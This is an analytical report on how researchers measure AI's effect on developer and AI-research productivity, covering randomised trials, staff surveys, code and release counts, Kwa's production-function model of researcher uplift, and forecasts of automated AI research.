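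| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse, and the trial needs more of them |
| Observing normal work | Nobody has to give up AI | AI users and their tasks differ from others |
| Questionnaires | Can cover work that no trial could randomise | People misjudge how much time AI saves |
| Testing agents on their own | Needs no human control group | Doesn't measure how much time people save |

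Raising pay is the most direct way to reduce refusals, but 800 two-hour tasks would cost $240,000 at $150 an hour, compared with $80,000 at $50. Higher pay also can't make developers' time reports accurate when they run several agents at once.

Randomising developers rather than tasks would make refusal worse, because half of the developers would have to work entirely without AI. If each developer did about 14 tasks, as in the follow-up, and the correlation between one developer's task times was 0.3, the trial would also need about five times as many tasks as one with no such correlation (1 + 13 × 0.3 = 4.9).

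METR has since tried several of the other methods. It surveyed people for their estimates of AI's value, though METR (2026) lists reasons to doubt the size of those estimates. It also studied a whole company from the inside. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal evidence that no trial could provide, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the assessment. Tests of agents working alone are also becoming less useful for the strongest models, because those models' abilities are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

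The most promising new design keeps a control group but lets it use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, describes a pilot that randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed factor of 1.8.

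Developers who won't work without AI may well agree to use last year's model. Everyone does the same task, so nobody can withhold it from the trial. Counting only active human time avoids having to decide how to count the minutes when an agent works alone.

However, the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 slows them down as much as the early-2025 tools did in METR's first trial, the figure is only 1.5 (0.84 × 1.8). Researchers could link such trials, each comparing a new model with the one before, but they would still need one comparison with unaided work, and each trial would add error.

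The task also suits AI unusually well. An agent can measure a script's running time after every attempt, whereas developers in the earlier trials had to satisfy reviewers who cared about style, documentation and existing users. Trials of the newer model on tasks like theirs would show whether it saves as much time when people have to judge the quality of the result.

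## Self-reports, code volume and delivered software

When developers won't work without AI, researchers can still ask people how much it helps them, count the code they produce, or count the software that reaches users. In 2026 these methods gave very different answers:

| Measure | Source | Level with AI relative to without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output, as staff estimated it | Anthropic | About 4 times |
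| Speed, as technical workers estimated it | METR | About 3 times |
| Value of work, as the same workers estimated it | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Pull requests per developer at one company | *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | 1.5 to 2.1 times |
| Commits on GitHub | Demirer and colleagues | 2.8 times |
| Releases on GitHub | Demirer and colleagues | 1.3 times |
| Early use of new apps | Demirer and colleagues | No increase |

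Some of the spread comes from differences in people, tools and dates. But the speed and value estimates come from the same people, and the commit and release figures from the same study, so the choice of measure also matters a great deal.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent thought AI made their work about three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about the value of the work to respondents, their teams or their leaders. One was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

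The answers differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on a project where AI makes no difference. In the other 4 hours, they use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. AI made building the dashboard ten times faster, and the whole week's work would have taken 76 hours without it, a speed factor of 1.9. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and spent all 40 hours on the project. If the dashboard is worth as much as 6 hours of project work, AI has raised the value of the week by only 5% (42/40).

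A question about speed is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the tasks. The researcher's speed factor is 1.9 for the tasks they did with AI but 1 for the tasks they would have done without it. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys tend to think of the tasks they did with AI, which gives the larger number. Value can also rise by more than speed if AI lets someone do important work they couldn't have done otherwise.

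METR considers value closer to what matters, but harder to judge. Someone who would need two months to match last month's work without AI should also say that they would have produced half as much value without it, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value.

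Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew about its 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If the survey's respondents overestimated AI's effect by the same factor as those developers, about 1.5, the median gain in value would be between 0.9 and 1.3 times. There is no strong reason to expect the same error with newer tools and different people, so this range only indicates how much overestimation could matter.

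A survey with a constant error could still measure change over time. METR used the same wording to ask respondents about three dates. They put their gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. But they were recalling the 2025 figure a year later. METR would like to survey the same people again to see whether their forecasts match their later reports. It also suggests asking managers and productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people using the tools.

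### Anthropic's staff surveys

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the dashboards. Anthropic's staff may have reported larger gains than METR's respondents because they had a stronger model or because they work for the company that makes it.

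Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower", partly because of METR's research on overestimates. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic adds that the answers varied widely and that a gain in personal productivity does not produce an equal gain in research progress.

The system card also reports that, in the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff credited the model with independently making several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but a smaller or different one than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only claims of success, so it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated. Still, these were skilled researchers judging specific, recent events,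 which should be easier than estimating what they would have done in a month without AI.

METR had criticised an earlier survey more sharply. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR reviewed that part of the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the lack of detail in the response options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

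Each of these problems can change the conclusion. If all 15 people in a survey answer "no", the share of all staff who would answer "yes" could still be as high as 18%. Asking whether AI can replace a researcher does not distinguish a model that speeds up research by 10% from one that triples its pace. METR similarly pointed out that the report's whole argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

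METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The March poll had a much larger sample, but it also asked people to estimate what they would have done without AI. Which error is harmful depends on what the survey is used to argue. Answers that understate AI's abilities would make the February risk look too low, while answers that overstate them would make the March gain look too high.

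### What Anthropic's staff think of Claude's code

Anthropic calls code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. In June 2026, it wrote that a gap between humans and AI remained in understandability but was closing fast. It reported that its staff did not fully agree, but that many believed Claude's code had been worse than human code at Anthropic in late 2025 and had since become roughly as good. The company expected Claude's code to be better than human code within the year.

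A highlighted sentence beside this passage omits the disagreement, presents the comparison as fact, and predicts that Claude's code will be "strictly better" within the year. Quoting only that sentence makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The full passage is also slightly inconsistent, since it describes a remaining gap and then rough parity.

The staff's opinion deserves some weight. They work with both AI-written and human-written code every day and have to deal with any problems that arise when they change it. Anthropic also considers its engineers among the best in the world, so matching their code would be a high standard. And a company that sells a coding tool has little reason to admit that the tool's code was recently worse than its engineers' unless people there believed it.

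However, the staff knew which code Claude had written, and they have an interest in Claude's success. Anthropic doesn't report how many people held each view, what it asked them or which code they had in mind. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, so there was less new human code for comparison. If people were still writing the most difficult parts by hand, their code might have looked worse only because the problems were harder.

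A blinded comparison would be more convincing. Engineers could rate matched samples of code without knowing who wrote them, as the maintainers did in METR's study of SWE-bench solutions. Some would recognise Claude's style, but Anthropic could ask them to guess the author and check whether their ratings depended on the guess.

Anthropic offers more evidence that the code works. Its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year earlier. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of coding sessions succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and it counted one as successful if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. That measure would miss a fault, such as a time-zone error in a refund rule, if neither the engineer nor the judge noticed it. Engineers who trust Claude more may also check its code less,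 which would raise the success rate even if the code stayed the same.

### A company that ordered its output doubled

Counts of code don't depend on memory. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the results are closer to a best case than to an average.

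Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, even among developers with no recorded AI use. AI reviewers or unrecorded tools may have helped these developers too, so the researchers estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level in total.

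Even the lower figure is uncertain, because doing more work may lead developers to use more AI. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

A target also gives developers a reason to split their work into more pull requests, but they don't seem to have done so here. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were therefore producing more code, but the study couldn't measure how much that code accomplished, and some of the extra length may come from AI writing wordier code.

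The gain was also larger in newer repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. This is consistent with METR's early-2025 trial, which found no speed gain on large, mature projects.

### What a steady revert rate can show

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not become a larger share of the company's pull requests. They probably would have if hurried reviewers had let through many changes that quickly broke the product, so this is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

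The number of failures can rise even if the revert rate doesn't. At the same rate, twice as many pull requests mean twice as many reverts. The researchers estimate a smaller rise per developer at the company. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests. But the company also had more active developers, and its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. With only a slight fall in the share of pull requests reverted, the company as a whole would have had well over twice as many reverts.

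Growth in output can also make the share of reverts look too low, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. If a team always reverts 2% of its pull requests three months after merging them, and its output grows by 10% a month, reverts will make up only 1.5% of each month's pull requests (2/1.1³).

Developers often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, so their share rose from about 14% to about 20%. The researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker and couldn't tell whether these fixes addressed faults in new AI code or old faults that developers finally had time for. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request than after merging one without the label. But they were also 4.8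 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier. This comparison would also miss faults that a colleague repaired or that surfaced a month later.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar change in another set of pull requests. People still reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI, but their comments per 1,000 lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. If automated reviewers don't make up for the reduced human review, more faults will remain in the code without appearing in the revert rate.

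### From commits to downloads

Demirer and colleagues measured what happened to the extra code after developers wrote it. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | All tools, including agents working alone |
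|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

A release is a packaged version of a project that people can install. The increase shrinks at nearly every step towards a release, and the effect measured in lines of code is more than 50 times as large as the effect measured in releases.

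The often-quoted 180% increase in commits is the sum of three separate estimates, 36%, 109% and 34%, from people who adopted different tools between 2022 and 2025, so it does not show that any one group of developers increased its commits by that much. It also averages percentage changes, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Agents working alongside a developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

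Some of the increase may also come from people adopting AI just as they begin a busy period. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, were still making 23% more commits months later. The release figure leaves out any contribution from agents working alone, because they cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, the gap is still large, with 145% more commits and 30% more releases.

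Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. But total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. The researchers measured use by downloads on Android and Chrome and by the number of ratings on the iPhone.

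A larger share of new apps also attracted few users. On the iPhone, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues seem to go too far in taking this as evidence that the extra apps did not serve users with unusual needs either. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still have risen by a third.

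### Why more code has not brought more use

Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people limit the later stages of production. Someone still has to review the code, test it, decide what to release and persuade people to use it. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If output from the earlier stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by:

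(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code 3.28-fold. From that increase, the formula predicts a 1.54-fold rise in files changed and, four steps later, a 1.09-fold rise in releases. The measured rises were 1.51-fold and 1.10-fold. Even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%, because human effort would limit it. Agents increase files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts, presumably because they also help with those later stages. If so, the gap between code and releases could narrow as agents take on more of the work.

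The researchers chose the formula's two parameters to fit the autocomplete results, so the close match there doesn't prove that human effort is the limit. Low-value code could produce the same pattern. If AI writes three lines where a person would write one, or makes it easy to start projects that nobody needs, lines and commits will rise much faster than useful releases. The growing share of apps without an audience and the gap between speed and value in METR's survey both support this explanation.

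Delay could also explain part of the gap. The effect on releases built up gradually after developers adopted agents, and the app-store data cover barely a year of widespread agent use. New apps need time to improve and to attract users. If delay is the main reason, apps released in 2025 should gain more users in their second year than earlier apps did, which we would not expect if most of them are of low value.

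Downloads can also stay flat when software improves. People have limited time for apps, so a better calendar app may take users from an old one without adding to total use. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and the measure of early use covers only new apps, so it misses improvements to existing ones. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand, and none of them would appear as a new app. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work, but Anthropic says this kind of work would not have happened without Claude. The value of the fixes therefore depends on how much trouble the errors were causing rather than on how long a person would have taken to make them.

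## From lines of code to research output

Forecasters want to know how much faster AI makes research, but the figures that AI companies publish are often about code. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

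Neither figure implies the other. Claude could write 80% of the code with no rise in output, if engineers wrote less themselves. At eight times the 2024 output, the code not credited to Claude could still be up to 1.6 times everything an engineer merged that year (8 × 0.2). Much of that code may not be handwritten, because it includes machine-generated files and some of Claude's code that Anthropic's tracking missed. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

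Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding, but a model can still write more code than necessary. The baseline is also unclear, because the article's introduction compares today's output with 2021–2025, while its main text uses 2024. Output was flat until the end of 2024 and then rose, so the increase can't be exactly eightfold against both.

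### Kwa's model

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research. He used a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Before AI, researchers spent a share β of their time coding and the rest on work such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and writing. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and the other work stays the same, research output Y rises by a factor of M^β, the researcher uplift. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With M = 8, he gets an uplift of 8^0.5 = 2.83.

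An uplift of 2.83 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything. Hiring 2.83 times as many researchers would help less, because output grows more slowly than team size.

The result depends heavily on β. The uplift is 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary β.

He also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Some evidence suggests that it can help. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course and had Claude models suggest a next step. A judge, also a Claude model, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of these cases. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions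 higher only about 20% of the time.

### Complements and substitutes

Code and other work can be complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Ten extra training scripts won't help a researcher who has no time to read the results. Code can also substitute for other work. A researcher with a fast agent can code and run five methods instead of thinking hard about which is best. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which rises as replacement gets easier. It is 0 if the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and 1 in the Cobb–Douglas formula.

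Kwa recalculated the uplift for a range of values, each time requiring that researchers produce eight times as much code and divide their time in the most productive way:

| σ | Coding uplift needed | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
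| 3 (very easy to substitute) | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If other work is the bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must make coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code can replace other work, researchers code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough.

The researcher uplift barely changes because a higher σ has two opposite effects. It implies a smaller coding uplift, which lowers the result roughly in proportion to ln M, where M is the factor by which code increases. It also means researchers gain more from any given coding uplift, which raises the result roughly in proportion to (ln M)²/2. The two effects are equal when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, which happens to be close to the eightfold increase in code.

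The uplift estimate becomes only gradually more sensitive to σ if the real increase in code is smaller. At 4.4 times as much code, the uplift falls from 2.23 to 1.97 as σ rises from 0.5 to 2. Estimating from the coding uplift would be much less reliable. If we knew only that AI made coding 8 times as fast, the researcher uplift would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. Kwa therefore prefers to estimate from the amount of code, which also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

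If researchers must do coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each takes half their time, then AI that made coding instantaneous would let them do at most twice as much of both. An eightfold rise in code would be impossible. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence against such a strict bottleneck. Someone sure the bottleneck exists could equally take it as evidence that most of the new code is of little use.

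### Discounting the code

All these results treat a new line as equal to one written before 2025. They also assume that AI speeds up all code equally, which is doubtful because people check the code for a major training run more carefully than a script that draws one graph. Kwa therefore split code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumed that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on the rest. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, this implies that AI makes low-stakes coding 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Low-stakes work then takes about a quarter of coding time but produces about three-quarters of the lines. The researcher uplift falls to 2.49, and stays between 2.33 and 2.66 if low-stakes work used to take anywhere from 30% to 90% of coding time.

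Verbose AI code reduces the uplift further. An uncertain estimate from METR's early-2025 trial is that AI uses 1.83 lines where a person would use one. At that ratio, eight times as many lines contain only 4.4 times as much useful code, and the uplift with uneven speed-ups is 1.84 to 2.08.

Kwa makes no separate deduction for defects. Suppose that a quarter of the remaining code only repairs defects that AI caused. The factor would then fall from 4.4 to 3.3, and the simple Cobb–Douglas model would give an uplift of 1.8.

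| Assumption | Useful code relative to before AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 | 2.83 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more | 8 | 2.33–2.66 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 1.84–2.08 |
| Equal speed-ups, AI code is 1.83 times as long, and a quarter of it repairs AI's defects (hypothetical) | 3.3 | 1.8 |

A quarter is probably an overestimate. Even at the company that told its engineers to double their output, bug fixes rose to only about a fifth of pull requests, and some of those will have fixed human mistakes. But defects also take up time that produces no code, because someone has to notice the problem, find the cause and redo the affected work. If this took a tenth of the time researchers have for other work, the uplift in the illustration would fall from 1.8 to 1.7.

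Because the model takes a square root, an error in the amount of useful code causes a proportionally smaller error in the uplift. Halving the useful code lowers the uplift by 29%.

Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by more than about a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, and people have the impression that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. If so, most of the growth from 2.5 to 8 was real. Even if the earlier increase came entirely from wordier code, the 3.2-fold growth since then would give an uplift of 1.8. The argument's weak point is its reliance on impressions of how wordy the models are. Kwa also concedes that code could become more bloated as researchers stop having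 time to read it.

### Code that nobody needed

AI also makes it easy to write code that works but contributes little. At METR, Kwa has seen people use AI to write code they wouldn't have written by hand, such as code to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or to redo a project's whole statistical analysis for a single sanity check.

Kwa replies that the model already allows for some of this, because each extra piece of code adds less when other work is the bottleneck. He also argues that such code can't be worthless. Suppose a diagram would take 25 hours to code by hand but takes one hour with AI. A researcher who spends that hour on the diagram instead of handwriting core code presumably thinks the diagram is worth at least as much. Each of the 25 hours it would have taken by hand then counts for at least 4% of an hour of core code.

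A floor of 4% is still compatible with a large discount. If half the code in the 4.4-fold total is worth a tenth as much as the rest, the useful amount is only 2.4 times the old level, and the simple model gives an uplift of about 1.55.

The floor also fails if people choose badly how to spend their time. Kwa infers the value of code from the time that researchers give it, but they may write more code because directing an agent is fun or because company policy encourages it. Kwa attributes the overestimates in METR's 2025 trial partly to inexperience, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic, but he accepts that irrational choices may have a larger effect as AI gets faster. Also, some of the merged code is for products, and if the gains are mainly in jobs other than research, they speed up research less.

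The estimated uplift also depends on how the extra code is distributed among researchers. Kwa notes that the eightfold figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so it is a mean and doesn't describe the median engineer. Suppose one researcher in ten produces 71 times as much code as before and the other nine produce the same amount. The mean is still eight times the old level. But if we apply the square root to each person separately, the average uplift is only 1.7, because the one researcher's uplift shrinks to about 8.4 while the other nine stay at 1.

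Kwa thinks these problems would need to have very large effects to bring the uplift below 2, and his central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush, for example, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has perhaps 2.5 times as much real code, which would make the uplift 1.6. He is also more worried than Kwa about which people the average covers.

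Rush has the stronger argument about how much we can infer from the line count. The discounts are plausible, and because they multiply, two moderate ones are enough to bring the result below 2. Kwa's calculation is still useful because it shows which measurements would settle the question. Anthropic could measure how researchers divide their time, and could compare how wordy human and AI code are by removing redundant lines from samples of each.

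### From researcher uplift to R&D acceleration

A researcher who thinks up and codes an experiment three times as fast still has to wait for the computers to run it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety research organisation, combines the two inputs like this:

speed of algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

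Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to build and train models. With no extra computing power, an uplift of 2.83 makes this progress 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast, where 0.55 is the weight on labour. Redwood Research is unsure of the weights and also finds a labour weight of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make progress 1.37 or 2.07 times as fast.

Kwa uses 1.77 as his estimate of R&D acceleration. But companies also improve their models by training them with more computing power, and Redwood Research attributes about a third of AI progress to this. If researchers speed up only the other two-thirds, overall progress is (2/3 × 1.77) + 1/3, or about 1.5 times as fast. This adjustment matters because Anthropic's warning threshold is a doubling of overall progress. Kwa expects Anthropic to reach that threshold at a researcher uplift of about 3.5, while Redwood Research puts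 the figure at about 5.3.

The smaller number doesn't reassure Kwa, because computing power is growing too. He says it triples every year, which by itself would multiply the speed of research by about 1.6 (3^0.45). R&D acceleration counts only the speedup from AI's help, so research could be getting much faster while the published acceleration stays low.

### One company, several true numbers

Suppose a company's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, AI writes 85% of it, and it takes twice as many lines to do the same job. Coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and they still spend half their time on it. The company could truthfully publish any of these:

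| Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "AI writes 85% of our code" | Share of merged lines |
| "Our engineers produce 8 times as much code" | Lines per person |
| "AI makes our programmers 4 times as productive" | Coding uplift, after allowing for verbosity |
| "AI makes our researchers twice as productive" | Researcher uplift, 4^0.5 |
| "AI speeds up our progress by about 30%" | R&D acceleration, (2/3 × 2^0.55) + 1/3 |

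A reader who sees only the second claim could expect progress several times faster than one who sees only the last.

Anthropic's published figures have varied in much the same way. In spring 2026, staff estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, but the system card for Mythos Preview described the effect on the company's overall progress as "well short of" a doubling. Redwood Research objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the fourfold figure meant, and guessed that the real uplift for researchers was about 1.55x. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview could make a small training program run about 52 times as fast, compared with about 3 times for a model from a year earlier. The 52-fold figure measures the speed of that program, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

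In August, Anthropic said in its risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code but that research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a factor of just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly summarized the central estimate, but it would fit 1.2 equally well. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

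### Working backwards from better models

Researchers can avoid counting code by measuring how quickly a company's models improve and working backwards to the uplift, since useless or faulty code doesn't improve a model. METR has measured the rate of improvement at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

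In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the twofold acceleration to mean that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. By Redwood Research's formula, that requires a researcher uplift of about 3.7. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) started from the full twofold acceleration, gave labour and computing power equal weight, and got an uplift of 4 to 9. She raised this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the uplift at about 12.

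These estimates are for October, several months after the code figures, so they don't contradict a lower uplift in the spring. They also depend on how much of the acceleration had other causes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If AI contributed a factor of only 1.4, the same formula gives a researcher uplift of about 2.4, close to Kwa's central estimate from code.

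### Faults in research code

Figures for merged code leave out much of what researchers write, because researchers often use a script for one experiment and never merge it. Many faults in such a script do no harm. If it draws the right graph, it doesn't matter that it is hard to read, contains duplicated code or would crash on a date in another format. Counts of scanner warnings and duplicated lines therefore overstate the harm from AI code in throwaway experiments.

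A fault that changes the result without any visible sign is much worse. A script might accidentally include the test questions in the training data, so that a useless method gets an excellent score. Or it might ignore a setting, so that a comparison of two methods actually runs the same one twice. In both cases the code finishes normally and produces a believable number. Anthropic describes a visible failure, in which a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crash to a single debugging flag in about two hours. If the flag had slightly corrupted the results instead, the jobs might have run for weeks before anyone noticed.

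Even a low rate of silent faults can waste a lot of research time, because most research ideas fail. Suppose a tenth of a team's ideas would work, and the team has time for 100 experiments a month without AI and 200 with it. A silent fault reverses the result of 1% of experiments without AI and 5% with it, and following up each false success takes as much time as 10 experiments. Without AI, the team completes about 92 experiments and finds 9.1 good ideas a month. With AI, it completes about 138 and finds 13.1. The team can run experiments twice as fast, but it finds only 44% more good ideas, and about a third of its apparent successes are false.

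Researchers usually discover false successes when they try to build on them. A fault that makes a good idea look bad is harder to discover, because people rarely repeat a failed experiment. Records of faults in research code will therefore omit many of the most harmful faults.

AI could also reduce these losses. A researcher can have a second agent write the same experiment from scratch and investigate any differences in the results. Two agents may misread the instructions in the same way, but the check should catch many ordinary slips. The check also doubles the amount of code without adding any function, so a correction for verbosity would count half of it as padding. Similarly, one of Kwa's examples of barely useful code is redoing a whole statistical analysis as a sanity check. This wastes time if the first analysis was right, but it may save months of work if it was wrong.

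## How measurement error moves forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over AI research, and since August 2026 it has preferred to start from coding uplift. It used to rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes successfully half the time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough, and that they found its coding uplift easier to guess. Their forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

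### From uplift to a date

The simplest version of the model uses U − 1, where U is the coding uplift. If AI makes no difference, U is 1, so U − 1 is the gain from AI. The model assumes that this gain doubles every d months and calculates when U will reach the Automated Coder's level, A:

months to wait = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

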